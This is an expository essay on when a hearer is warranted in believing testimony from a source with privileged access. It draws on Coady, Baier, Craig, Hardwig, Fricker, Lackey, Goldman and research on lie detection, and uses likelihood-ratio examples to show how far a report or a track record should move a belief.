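# When to trust a source that can see what you cannot: conditions for warranted belief in testimony

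## Testimony, privileged access and the hearer who cannot check

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief, testimony is a speaker's statement that something is so, which a hearer takes as a reason to believe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that testimony in this sense happens whenever one person tells another something, as when a passer-by gives directions. People get a large share of their beliefs this way, including their own date of birth and the existence of cities they have never visited. Philosophers ask when such beliefs are reasonable. The question is hardest when the speaker can find out something the hearer cannot, because the hearer then has little or nothing of his own to compare the report with.

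Philosophers disagree about how much the definition of testimony should require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out C. A. J. Coady's influential account, which has three conditions: the statement must be evidence for what it states, and the speaker must offer it as evidence; the speaker must have the competence or credentials to state the matter truly; and the statement must bear on an unresolved question, for people who need evidence about it. Critics object that someone who announces that humans spontaneously combust all the time, to a listener who knows he is unreliable on the subject, seems to have testified even though his word is no evidence. Elizabeth Fricker accordingly places no restriction on the subject matter or on the speaker's relation to it. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes what a speaker intends to convey from what a hearer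 reasonably takes the speaker to convey, and counts both as testimony. A wide definition is more useful to a hearer, because if testimony required competence, he would have to know whether the speaker was competent before he could say whether he had heard testimony.

Warrant is what makes a belief reasonable to hold. Philosophers also speak of justification, rationality and entitlement, but they use these words differently. Tyler Burge, for instance, reserves "justification" for cases where the believer is aware of what entitles him to the belief. A belief can be true without being warranted, or warranted but false. A man who reads in his tea leaves that the train will be late has no warrant for believing it, even if the train is late. A passenger who believes the station announcer has warrant, even if the announcer has misread the timetable.

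Epistemic dependence is reliance on another person's evidence or judgement because one lacks it oneself. The phrase is the title of a 1985 paper by John Hardwig, who defended the layperson's reliance on experts. *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality* (Queloz 2018) reconstructs a line of thought in which Bernard Williams imagined a simple society whose members need to know about the dangers and opportunities around them. They are in different places at different times, so nobody's own senses are enough, and they do better if they pool what they learn. The pool is only as good as the contributions to it, so its users need contributors who take care to get their beliefs right, which Williams called Accuracy, and who pass on what they actually believe, which he called Sincerity.

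### Three kinds of privileged access

A speaker has privileged access to something when they have a way of finding it out that the hearer lacks. This access can come from the speaker's position, their competence, or being the person whose experience is in question.

The first kind of privileged access comes from position. A lookout at the top of a tree sees a tiger heading for the village, while the people below see only trunks and undergrowth. Eyewitnesses, police informants and company insiders are in the lookout's situation, since they were in the street or the meeting and the hearer was not. The hearer could have had the same access, for example by climbing the tree. But that chance has often passed by the time he hears the testimony. A juror who hears about a collision cannot go back and watch it.

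A specialist may see exactly what the hearer sees and learn more from it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hearer learns that the plant in front of him is Pacific poison oak. In one version he is told by Suneet, who lives in the area and knows a little about plants, and in another by Margae, who has a doctorate in plant biology and studies this species. The hearer can see the same leaves but cannot identify the plant himself. He could acquire Margae's access through years of study, but he wants to know now whether to touch the plant, and nobody has time to study every field he depends on in that depth.

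The first-person standpoint is different because the hearer cannot occupy it. When a patient tells a dentist that a tooth hurts, the dentist can see decay, tap the tooth and watch the patient flinch, and she may well have had toothache herself. But she cannot feel this patient's pain, and neither a better vantage point nor more training would let her. Even her outward evidence depends on earlier testimony, because people learned how well a flinch indicates pain partly by hearing from those who flinched that it hurt.

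Many reports depend on both the speaker's position and her competence. A surgeon who describes what she found during an operation was in a position to see the tissue and had the training to identify it. A layman beside her would have seen it without knowing what it was.

### Being well placed and being right

A speaker who can see what the hearer cannot may still get it wrong. A lookout may mistake a stray calf for a tiger at dusk, a botanist may misidentify a seedling, and people make mistakes about their own minds too. Access does usually help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that friends are probably very reliable about the music they like, while some of them are much less reliable about politics. But the difference in access that makes the speaker more likely to be right also keeps the hearer from noticing the speaker's mistakes, because a mistaken shout of "tiger" sounds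 the same as a correct one to someone on the ground.

A report can fail because the speaker lacks competence, meaning he is not likely to get the matter right, or because he lacks sincerity, meaning he does not say what he believes. Sanford Goldberg compares two cases. In both, Wilma has known Fred for a long time and knows that he is highly reliable. He tells her that Barney has been at the stonecutters' conference all day, and she believes him. In the first case Fred speaks from knowledge. In the second he has made the story up for reasons of his own, which he has never done before, and Barney happens to have been at the conference anyway. Fred seems equally sincere and competent in both cases, so Wilma cannot tell them apart. Goldberg holds that she knows where Barney was only in the first case, although her own thinking is the same in both. He and others conclude that the standing of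 a belief based on testimony depends partly on what goes on in the speaker. Even someone who rejects that conclusion can accept that a careful hearer with good reasons may hold a belief that is true only by luck.

Paul Faulkner holds beliefs from testimony to a higher standard than beliefs from perception because speakers, unlike objects, can lie. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Green's reply that people can also deceive the senses, by planting fake objects. Green is right, but someone who suspects that an apple is wax can bite it, while a dentist has no comparable way to check a patient's pain.

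### Trusting a person and relying on one

The moral philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes relying on people from trusting them, and a hearer can depend on a speaker in either way. Relying on people means counting on them to behave a certain way, whether out of habit, fear, or a wish for profit, while trusting them means counting on their good will. Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them, because they had depended on his habits and not on any good will toward them. People often rely on and trust the same person. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed. As a first approximation, Baier defined trust as "accepted vulnerability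 to another's possible but not expected ill will".

A hearer can rely on a speaker with or without trusting them. A detective who believes an accomplice because the man is terrified of a longer sentence relies on him without trusting him. A traveller who asks a stranger the way does trust her, in Baier's view, and trusts her, among other things, to say so if she doesn't know. Both hearers may end up with warranted beliefs, but those beliefs can fail in different ways. The detective, for instance, has to worry that somebody else has frightened the accomplice more.

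Warranted belief in testimony does not seem to require that the speaker bear the hearer good will. A historian can believe a seventeenth-century diarist who had never heard of him and bore him no good will, as long as she wrote down what she believed. Good will is not enough either, since a kind friend may say that a recital went well when she thinks it went badly. The speaker's sincerity is what matters, and good will is at best one of its causes.

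Baier's account describes the position of a hearer without access very well. Trust matters, in Partha Dasgupta's phrase, "before one can monitor" what others do (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of trust). Philosophers debate whether a person who watches another closely enough still counts as trusting him (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). The question hardly arises for the hearer of a report about someone else's pain, because he cannot observe the pain. He needs to know when his vulnerability is reasonable, and Baier offered two quite different standards for this: good grounds for confidence in the other's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. The stranger giving directions easily meets the second standard but may not meet the first.

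### Craig's good informant

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig approached the hearer's problem by asking what people need the concept of knowledge for, rather than pursuing the usual search for its necessary and sufficient conditions. According to Kusch and McKenna's summary in *The Genealogical Method in Epistemology*, his answer is that people need it to flag good informants. Craig pictured a small, cooperative community whose members talk face to face and differ in skill. An inquirer there wants to know whether something is so and cannot find out directly. He looks for an informant with six features: she is as likely to be right as his current needs require, she is honest, she can get him to believe her, he can reach her here and now, he can understand her, and he can detect that she is a good informant on the matter. A typical good informant has all six, but Craig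 did not intend them as a strict definition, and the concept is still useful when some are missing.

Craig distinguishes informants from mere sources of information. MacBain (2004) explains in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants* that only an informant can understand why the inquirer wants to know. A wet umbrella in the hall is a source of information about the weather, while its owner is an informant who may add, without being asked, that the rain is easing off. The distinction is similar to Baier's between trust and reliance.

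For a hearer who cannot check, the sixth feature matters most. He needs what Craig called an indicator property, which is a property of the source that he can detect and that correlates with being right. Being at the top of a tree is such a property when the question is whether a tiger is coming. The hearer must be able to detect it before he knows the answer, because once he knows the answer he has no reason to ask.

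Critics have objected to the role of detectability in Craig's theory. Jonathan Dancy argued that people looking for a healer naturally want one they can recognise, but being recognisable is no part of being a doctor. Richard Feldman pointed to the person who knows something but will never tell anyone, and so is a knower but not much of an informant. MacBain replies on Craig's behalf that a practical reconstruction of a concept can survive a few counterexamples. A hearer doesn't have to settle this dispute about what knowledge is. Dancy's analogy even shows why a hearer needs detectability, since a patient who cannot tell doctors from quacks gains little from having some doctors in the room.

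A condition for trusting a source must pick out sources that are more likely to be right, and the hearer must be able to tell whether a source meets it. Even perfect honesty gives him no reason to believe one speaker over another if nobody can detect it. A confident manner is easy to detect, but it may have very little to do with being right.

The three kinds of access differ in how easily a hearer can recognise a good informant. People on the ground can see the lookout's position, but hearers cannot see a specialist's competence, so they rely on a stand-in such as a degree or a recommendation. Craig thought that people would come to treat "being recommended" as an indicator property in its own right. That works only if the recommender can tell good informants from bad, and Dancy worried that some recommenders are worse at this than the person they advise. In the first-person case, everyone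 can see that the patient has the access because it is her own tooth, but they cannot see her sincerity or her skill in describing the pain in the same way.

### How far a report should move a belief

"Goes with being right" admits of degrees, and probability theory supplies a measure. The likelihood ratio of a report is how much more probable the report is if its content is true than if it is false. A hearer begins with prior odds, his odds before he hears the report, and multiplies:

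$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{false})}$$

Suppose a lookout shouts "tiger" on 60% of the occasions when there is one and on 20% of the occasions when there isn't, a ratio of 3. If a villager thought a tiger as likely as not, the shout raises his odds from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If he had started at 1%, the same shout would bring him only to about 3%, and he would need a ratio of 297 to reach 75%. Whether 75% is enough depends on what he needs the answer for, as in Craig's first requirement. It is ample for leaving the path, but he would want to be more than 75% sure that there was no tiger before staying on it. Alvin Goldman is among the philosophers who have used Bayesian reasoning like this to explain how a hearer can get reasons for accepting a speaker's word.

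The ratio differs from how often the speaker is right. If tigers come one day in a thousand, a lookout who calls "no tiger" every morning without looking is right 99.9% of the time. But his call is equally probable whether or not there is a tiger, so its ratio is 1 and nobody who hears it should change their beliefs about whether a tiger is there.

The ratio depends on both the speaker's competence and her sincerity. If she forms the right belief about a yes-or-no question nine times in ten, whichever answer is true, and always says what she believes, her report has a ratio of 9. If she instead lies at random one time in ten, saying the opposite of what she believes, she says "yes" in 82% of the cases where yes is true and 18% of those where it isn't. The ratio then falls by roughly half, to about 4.6.

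The same arithmetic shows why a hearer needs to be able to recognize a good source. Suppose half the village's lookouts are sharp-eyed and shout on 90% of the occasions when there is a tiger and 10% of those when there is none, while the other half shout half the time whether or not there is a tiger. A villager who cannot tell them apart should give any shout a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3, which takes him from even odds to 70%. If only the sharp-eyed lookouts wear red scarves, and all of them do, a shout from a scarf-wearer takes him to 90% and a shout from anyone else leaves him at 50%, although the lookouts' eyesight has not changed. If the other lookouts start wearing red scarves too, he can no longer tell them apart, and a shout takes him only to 70% again.

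## Whether a hearer may believe without independent reasons

A villager who can recognise the sharp-eyed lookouts by their red scarves has an independent reason to believe their shouts. Many hearers lack a reason this good, and philosophers disagree about how much independent support they need. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, began by listing things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, and he asked whether this made the beliefs irrational.

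### Hardwig's argument

By evidence for a proposition Hardwig meant anything that counts towards establishing its truth, whether a fact or a sound argument. His argument concerns an expert, A, a layman, B, and a proposition, p:

1. A has good reasons to believe p, in the form of evidence, and B does not.
2. B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, because he has good reasons to believe that she has carried out the necessary inquiry.
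3. Anyone with good reasons to believe that another person has good reasons to believe p thereby has good reasons to believe p himself.
4. So B has good reasons to believe p.
5. B's reasons are evidence about A, and they are not evidence for p.
6. So B may rationally believe p without having evidence for it.

Hardwig defended step 3 by arguing that denying it has plainly absurd consequences. In a complex culture, people collectively know far more that is relevant to anyone's beliefs than one person could learn. If only first-hand evidence could make a belief rational, a very large share of everyone's beliefs would be irrational, and individuals would become less rational as their culture learned more.

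Step 3 gets weaker as the chain gets longer, though. Suppose B is 90% sure that A has good reasons, and claims backed by reasons that good are true 90% of the time. B can then be at least 81% confident in p, and slightly more because p might be true even if A's reasons are bad. If he needs a third person to vouch for A, and each of the three links is 90% reliable, that minimum falls to 73%. Hardwig himself noted that a patient who asks his doctor about the local cardiologists has only extended his reliance on experts.

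Hardwig held that B can have good reasons to believe p even when B is A's inferior in four respects. B has not carried out the inquiry himself. He is not competent to do so, and perhaps never could be. He cannot assess the merits of A's evidence, and he may not even understand it or how it supports p. Hardwig thought he could understand studies of how the mass media affect voters, but not judge their methods. He could not read the mathematics behind relativity, and his struggles with first-year calculus suggested that no amount of study would change that.

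Hardwig concluded that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. B can raise an objection, but only someone with A's training can tell whether it is good, so B may have to give up an objection that still seems good to him. Hardwig made an exception for objections to the expert herself, for instance that she is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. These objections matter more to laymen than to fellow experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments directly.

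Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported an experiment on short-lived "charmed" particles. William Bugg, one of the 99, explained the procedure to him. The equipment took about 50 person-years of work, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups went through more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated 47 charm events. Many of the 99 would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. The experimentalists could not have made the changes to theory that their result might call for, most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the team as a whole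 knows the result.

### Whether an expert's word is evidence

Critics have concentrated on step 5. Hardwig defended it by observing that the case for p is no stronger after B learns that A has evidence. He also observed that a chain of people who cite one another must end with somebody who has the evidence, because citing authorities does not establish that anything is true. Both observations are correct about the total evidence for p, but B wants to know what he himself should believe. Almassi (2007) argued in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* that B has evidence for p, namely his good reason to believe that A has good reason to believe p.

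Moretti's *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence* supports the same conclusion with probability theory. Moretti counts something as evidence for p if learning it should raise one's confidence in p. He uses a theorem that A's assertion makes p more probable if three conditions hold. The assertion must make it more probable that A has strong evidence, and her having strong evidence must make p more probable. Once B knows whether she has strong evidence, hearing the assertion must also not lower his confidence in p. Moretti restricts the argument to mathematics and natural science, because an economist who predicts a crash may help to cause it.

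Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A has strong evidence for p. With that evidence, p is 95% likely, and without it, 40% likely. B's confidence in p is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 51%. When A asserts p, B becomes 90% sure that she has strong evidence, and his confidence in p rises to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 89.5%. A can already see her evidence, so her own assertion should not change her confidence.

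Step 5 also conflicts with what Hardwig wrote about science. If testimony is never evidence, a physicist who takes her premises from colleagues often has no evidence for her conclusions. A layman who knows how physicists work then has no good reason to believe that she has evidence, though step 2 requires him to have one. Hardwig could answer that he meant evidence for the community as a whole, which gains no evidence when one member repeats another's result. Moretti replies that this answer would not resolve the conflict.

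The objection seems right, but most of the argument holds without step 5. B may still rationally believe things he could not assess or even understand, and he now has evidence for them. That evidence is only as good as his reasons for thinking A has done the work.

### Trust that is partly blind

B often has few such reasons. Hardwig (1991), in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge*, argued that scientists frequently cannot establish whether a colleague in another speciality is honest and careful. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, quotes his conclusion that scientists have to trust one another, and so rely on their colleagues' character as well as their skill. Hardwig called this trust "at least partially blind". Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that Hardwig then dropped the qualification and wrote simply of blind knowledge. Goldman saw a kind of scepticism in this, since "blind"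 seems to imply that a layman cannot be rationally justified in trusting an expert.

Kappel noticed that Hardwig's 1985 argument does not need trust, because if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, those reasons support his belief in p. B needs trust when he lacks sufficient evidence that A has done her part, although nothing suggests that she hasn't. Step 2 is false of this hearer, so Hardwig's argument cannot show that he may believe her. Kappel thinks that B can still have warrant if he is disposed to believe some sources and not others, and to stop believing a source when something counts against it.

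### Positive reasons or a default right

Reductionists disagree with Kappel about this hearer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if he has positive reasons for thinking her testimony reliable, and those reasons must not rest ultimately on more testimony. He must also have no undefeated defeaters, where a defeater is information that removes or weakens the warrant for a belief. Reductionism goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Its opponents, who trace their view to Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, hold that hearers have a default entitlement, a right to believe a speaker without reasons for thinking her reliable, as long as nothing counts against believing her.

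The best argument for reductionism is that a default entitlement to believe testimony would permit gullibility. Elizabeth Fricker mentions a reader who comes across an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook in which they seem to have written, in English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no evidence for or against the aliens' honesty, and it seems irrational for him to believe them.

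Reductionists differ about what the positive reasons should concern. Some require reasons to think that testimony is generally reliable. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could collect them, because a hearer who checks Alice's word against Bill's must then check Bill's against somebody else's, and nobody has time to confirm enough facts alone. Goldman tentatively suggests that small children may manage it. A child hears people talk about the cat or the toy under the piano, sees those things, and sees that the speaker is looking at them too. She could reasonably conclude that people usually talk about what they are in a position to know. But she has checked only reports about things that she and the speaker can both see, which gives her much less evidence about reports on things that only the speaker can observe.

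On Fricker's version of reductionism, a hearer needs reasons to trust the particular speaker on the particular occasion. She requires hearers to monitor speakers for signs of insincerity or incompetence and to be ready to withhold belief. Her view therefore doesn't depend on showing that testimony is generally reliable. Critics object that three-year-olds cannot have such reasons about their parents, so Fricker exempts children who are still developing. An adult who arrives in a foreign country and asks a stranger the way to his hotel is harder to exempt. He seems entitled to believe her although he knows almost nothing about her. Tim Kenyon replies that the situation can give a hearer reasons even when he knows little about the speaker.

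Reid defended default entitlement by comparing testimony with perception. Nobody demands independent proof that their eyes are reliable before believing them. Reid also thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe what others say, and to sense when a speaker should not be trusted. Faulkner points out that speakers, unlike objects, can lie, which weakens the comparison.

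Under Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept anything intelligible that someone presents to him as true, unless he has stronger reasons not to. Burge held that this entitlement does not depend on experience of how honest people are. He argued that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources tend towards the truth. But a rational speaker may have good reasons to lie. Coady, following Donald Davidson's work on interpretation, argued that nobody could come to understand a language whose speakers' reports were mostly false. Even if he was right, people might learn a language from accurate talk about cats and weather while its speakers were often wrong about their own motives. Richard Moran instead bases the hearer's right to believe on the assurance that the speaker gives him.

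Lackey's own position is that the speaker must in fact be reliable and the hearer must have some positive reasons, though only enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational. The traveller may believe the stranger because he knows a good deal about people in general, even if he knows little about this one. The finder lacks comparable knowledge of aliens, and so may not believe them. But the reliability condition doesn't help a hearer decide whether to believe, because the speaker's reliability is what he was trying to find out. It only helps explain why his belief has warrant when it does.

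### The man who describes the cars

Goldman imagines a driver resting in his parked car with his eyes closed. He hears someone nearby describing the make and colour of the passing cars, and he is plausibly justified in believing the descriptions. Then he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded and isn't facing the traffic.

Everyone can agree that the driver should stop believing now that he has looked, but they disagree about whether he had warrant before. If hearers have a default entitlement, he did, because he knew nothing against the man. A reductionist can accept that only if the driver had positive reasons, for instance that people who describe passing cars can usually see them. If Lackey is right, the driver never had warrant, because the man was unreliable from the start. Goldman used the case to show that what a hearer discovers about a speaker matters a great deal,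 whether or not there is a default entitlement. He added that such an entitlement doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, since nobody can be entitled, all things considered, to believe both. He then discussed five kinds of evidence for choosing between them.

The driver could discover the blindfold by opening his eyes. Suppose instead that the man faces the road with his eyes shut behind dark glasses, and only he knows that he cannot see the cars. The driver looks, finds nothing wrong and goes on believing him. The driver has no defeater, so he meets the condition for default entitlement. He also has positive reasons, because the man appears well placed, and he has monitored the man as well as he could. Lackey would deny that the driver has warrant, even though he cannot discover the fact that deprives him of it.

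Finding no defeater should reassure a hearer only to the extent that he would have noticed one. Suppose one describer in five cannot see the cars. If all of these men wear blindfolds, and the driver would notice 95% of them, then finding no blindfold cuts the chance that this man cannot see from 20% to about 1%. If they instead shut their eyes behind dark glasses, and the driver would notice only 5% of them, the chance is still about 19%. Reports of pain are often like the second case, because a patient who exaggerates may be the only person who knows it. A hearer who may believe until something counts against the speaker is therefore least protected where the speaker's access is most private. Monitoring would protect him better if insincere speakers showed signs he could detect.

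### How well people detect lies

Psychologists have often tested whether people can tell when others are lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges, most of them college students. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages from 16 different speakers, usually with both sound and picture. A typical message lasted 52 seconds. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges had special training, used aids such as a polygraph, or already knew the speakers. In most of the samples, half the messages were lies, so a judge who guessed could expect to be right half the time.

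The judges were right 54% of the time on average. They correctly classified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. The best group averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but much of that spread came from the small number of judgements in some studies. Bond and DePaulo warned against dismissing this ability, because by a standard measure it is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. Still, it is little help to a hearer judging a single statement. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo later found only small differences in ability between individual judges, and experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

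Hearers do not solve the problem by being more suspicious. In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they also tended to reject more of the truths, and Bond and DePaulo attributed most of the difference between studies to how suspicious the judges were rather than how skilled. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig, 2011) describes one explanation, which is that people rely on a false stereotype of how liars behave. Bond and DePaulo describe the stereotypical liar as someone who fidgets and avoids eye contact. They also found that speakers look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, which could count against an honest patient who badly needs her dentist to believe her.

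At these rates, a hearer's impression that a speaker is truthful has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 (people judge 61% of truths and 53% of lies to be truthful), which raises the probability that the speaker is truthful from 50% to about 54%. In ordinary life he may do better to ignore such impressions. Suppose only one statement in ten is a lie, and he judges truths and lies as accurately as the people in the studies. He will be right about 60% of the time if he follows his impressions and 90% of the time if he believes everything. Following his impressions would be better only if believing a lie did him more than seven times as much harm as rejecting a truth.

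### Fricker and Michaelian on monitoring

*In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) used this research against Fricker. Michaelian argued that she overestimates both the dangers of blind trust and the benefits of monitoring, because beliefs formed by monitoring speakers are no more reliable than those formed by trusting them blindly. He accepted a version of her argument that hearers need independent reasons, but denied that they can get them in the way she supposes. Together these claims seem to imply that nobody learns anything from testimony, but Michaelian drew a more moderate conclusion because research on how people discover lies outside the laboratory suggests that they have other methods.

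Graham, in *Deception detection research*, makes a related criticism of several prominent epistemologists, who took it as well established that liars give off observable signs of insincerity. The research has refuted this. Other psychologists have defended something closer to Reid's position. Levine (2014) proposed that people start by presuming others are basically honest, and that this benefits them by making communication efficient. But a presumption that is useful overall can still badly mislead a hearer about a particular speaker.

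Fricker's side can fairly reply that the experiments tested only a small part of monitoring. Participants judged whether strangers who had been talking for about a minute were sincere. The experiments did not test whether hearers can tell if a speaker is competent or well placed, and a driver who notices a blindfold has monitored successfully without detecting a lie. Hearers outside the laboratory can also compare a statement with what they already know about the subject and the speaker. Anderson (2015), in *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection*, reports that, on the best evidence, accurate lie detection relies more on what people say than on how they say it. Dan Sperber and his colleagues argue that humans evolved mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance" that help keep communication reliable. Michaelian, in *The evolution of testimony*, replies that speakers' honesty explains most of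 that reliability.

It is reasonable, then, to expect a hearer to notice whether the speaker is facing the road, whether she has the relevant training, and whether her story fits the known facts, but not to read her sincerity in her face. However, a hearer without access has few facts to compare the story with. A dentist can see whether a tooth is decayed but cannot tell from that how much it hurts. To get better reasons for believing the patient, she has to look beyond the conversation, for instance at how the patient's earlier reports turned out.

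## Track record: what past accuracy shows

A track record consists of a source's past claims and the verdicts somebody later reached on them. A dentist has difficulty checking her patient's past reports of toothache because she could not feel that pain then, just as she cannot feel today's. Similarly, a layman who cannot tell whether a chemist is right about one reaction seems no better able to tell whether she was right about the last twenty.

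### How a layman can score an expert

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence for choosing between experts, but he also saw why a novice might struggle to check them. A scientist can judge a colleague's past claims by his own opinions on the subject, which Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration, but a novice has no such opinions, or none he trusts. He may be able to assess a few of the expert's claims anyway, but if anyone can assess them, it is unclear why they should count as part of her expertise.

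Goldman solved the puzzle by pointing out that a claim can be esoteric for a hearer, meaning that the hearer cannot assess it, and later become exoteric, or assessable, when the hearer's position changes. His example is the claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether this was true. On that day, anyone in the streets of Santa Fe will be able to see whether it is, without knowing any astronomy.

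A novice can wait until he can check claims himself, and then see who got them right. If an astronomer has repeatedly and correctly predicted the dates of eclipses years ahead, he can infer that she has a way of finding out that he lacks, even if he doesn't know what it is.

Repairs work the same way and take less time. The owner of a broken air conditioner may not know how to fix it, but he can feel the cold air once a mechanic has replaced a part. *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction* (Herrmann 2022) adds a novice who cannot solve a hard mathematical problem but has a reliable computer that checks answers. She can then tell whether an answer is right, so the answers become exoteric for her although she has learned no mathematics.

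Goldman argued that a novice can use a few verified experts to identify many others. Students trained by an expert with a good record probably share some of her information and methods, and she can also vouch for people she did not train. The inference gets weaker with each step away from the verified experts, because some experts are poor teachers or pass weak students.

Checking a source's track record also takes time and opportunity. Goldman conceded that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to find out how often each expert witness has been right. Outsiders can never check some claims, such as a patient's report of how much a tooth hurt.

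### What ten correct answers are worth

Suppose a hearer wonders whether a source is 95% accurate or merely guesses. He has her answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and all ten have turned out right. Each correct answer is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, times as probable from the accurate source as from the guesser. If the answers are independent, he can multiply:

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.5}\right)^{10} = 1.9^{10} \approx 613$$

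A hearer who began at even odds should now be 99.8% sure that the source is the accurate one. If the source had got one of the ten wrong, the likelihood ratio would have been only about 32, because the guesser is ten times as likely to make a mistake.

How much a forecaster's ten correct answers should raise a listener's trust in her depends on how he found her. Someone who guesses at ten yes-or-no questions gets them all right about once in 1,024 attempts, so a thousand guessers will probably include about one with a perfect record. If only one forecaster in a thousand has any skill, and he picks her because of her ten correct answers, the chance that she is skilled is only 38%.

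The strength of a track record also depends on how well someone without access would have done, as with the lookout who calls "no tiger" every morning. Suppose the correct answer is "no" nine times in ten, and we compare the accurate source with someone who always says "no". Each correct "no" then favors the accurate source by a ratio of only 0.95/0.9, and ten of them together give a ratio of about 1.7 instead of 613.

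Goldman stressed that experts often answer questions with far more than two possible answers. A patient asks which of tens of thousands of medicines will help, and the engineers who first planned a moon landing had to choose from indefinitely many sequences of steps. If exactly one of 10,000 medicines works and a good doctor finds it half the time, she is 5,000 times as likely to succeed on a single try as someone who picks at random.

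Few real successes are such strong evidence, since many patients recover without treatment. Goldman therefore had the novice check whether a treated system recovers faster than untreated ones. If 90% of a doctor's patients are well within a week, and 30% would have been well by then anyway, each recovery is three times as likely if the treatment works as if it does nothing, a ratio of 3. A few such recoveries are still good evidence, but the novice can calculate the ratio only if he knows how often untreated patients recover in the same time.

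### From checked claims to unchecked ones

A hearer usually needs a source's word on claims he hasn't checked, such as its next claim or one he will never be able to check. Ten correct answers on claims he has checked may give him very little reason to believe the source on these.

Suppose an honest source has a 95% chance of being right on any question, while an opportunist has a 95% chance when he expects the hearer to check and a 50% chance otherwise. If both expect to be checked on ten questions, each has about a 60% chance of getting them all right, so a perfect score isn't evidence for either kind of source. A hearer who thought the two equally likely before seeing the score should still think so. He should then give a claim that the source doesn't expect him to check a 72.5% chance of being right, which is the average of 95% and 50%. That figure would be the same after ten thousand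 correct answers to questions that the source expected him to check.

People sometimes behave like the opportunist. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2020) ran an experiment in which experts made announcements to investors over several rounds. Investors could detect some lies afterwards, while others remained deniable. When the experts had reputations to protect, they told fewer detectable lies but told deniable lies as often as before. Tergiman and Villeval concluded that people cared more about the consequences of being caught than about lying itself.

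A hearer can do better if he waits until the source has made its claims and then chooses at random which to check, because the opportunist cannot tell in advance which ones will be checked. If the hearer checks 100 claims this way and finds no errors, he can rule out error rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, since a source with a 3% error rate would pass with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A source who makes 10,000 claims a year could still make nearly 300 mistakes, and the hearer would need about 3,000 checks without an error to lower that limit to 0.1%.

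Random checks support a conclusion about unchecked claims because they make a certain assumption reasonable. The hearer has to assume that the source is as likely to be right about the claims he did not check as about those he did:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{unchecked}) = P(\text{right} \mid \text{checked})$$

If a hearer checks a random sample of a source's claims, their accuracy matches, apart from sampling error, the accuracy of all the claims he sampled from. It may not match the accuracy of next year's claims or of claims on another subject. Most hearers also haven't sampled at random, but have checked whichever claims happened to become checkable.

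The assumption may fail because the subject matter is different. Huang, in *Track Records*, notes that people sometimes treat success in making electric cars as evidence about making electric helicopters. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the two tasks have in common, which is hard for a novice to judge. The dentist faces a related problem, because her patient may be excellent at pointing to the decayed tooth and still exaggerate the pain, and she can check his record only on the pointing.

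Selective reporting can make a source look more accurate than it is. Imagine a tipster who writes to 1,024 households, telling half that a share will rise this week and half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 households that received the correct prediction, again telling half one thing and half the other. If he repeats this each week, after ten weeks one household has seen him get ten predictions right. He has shown no skill, but if its members knew only about their own letters, they might calculate a likelihood ratio of 613 in favour of his being right 95% of the time rather than guessing.

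Selection can also make a good source look worse. Huang points out that a top scientist who takes on only extremely difficult questions may have a poorer record than a less able colleague, and that experts may share their controversial beliefs more readily than their well-established ones. A novice who compares two success rates without knowing how hard the questions were may pick the wrong expert.

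Sometimes the source itself has changed. During the Second World War, German counter-intelligence gained control of a Soviet spy network, the Red Orchestra, and used it to radio Moscow information that was accurate at first. Moscow had a record of useful reports from the network, but people with opposite aims were now choosing what to send. Smaller changes matter too, as when a lookout's eyesight gets worse or a newspaper replaces its editors.

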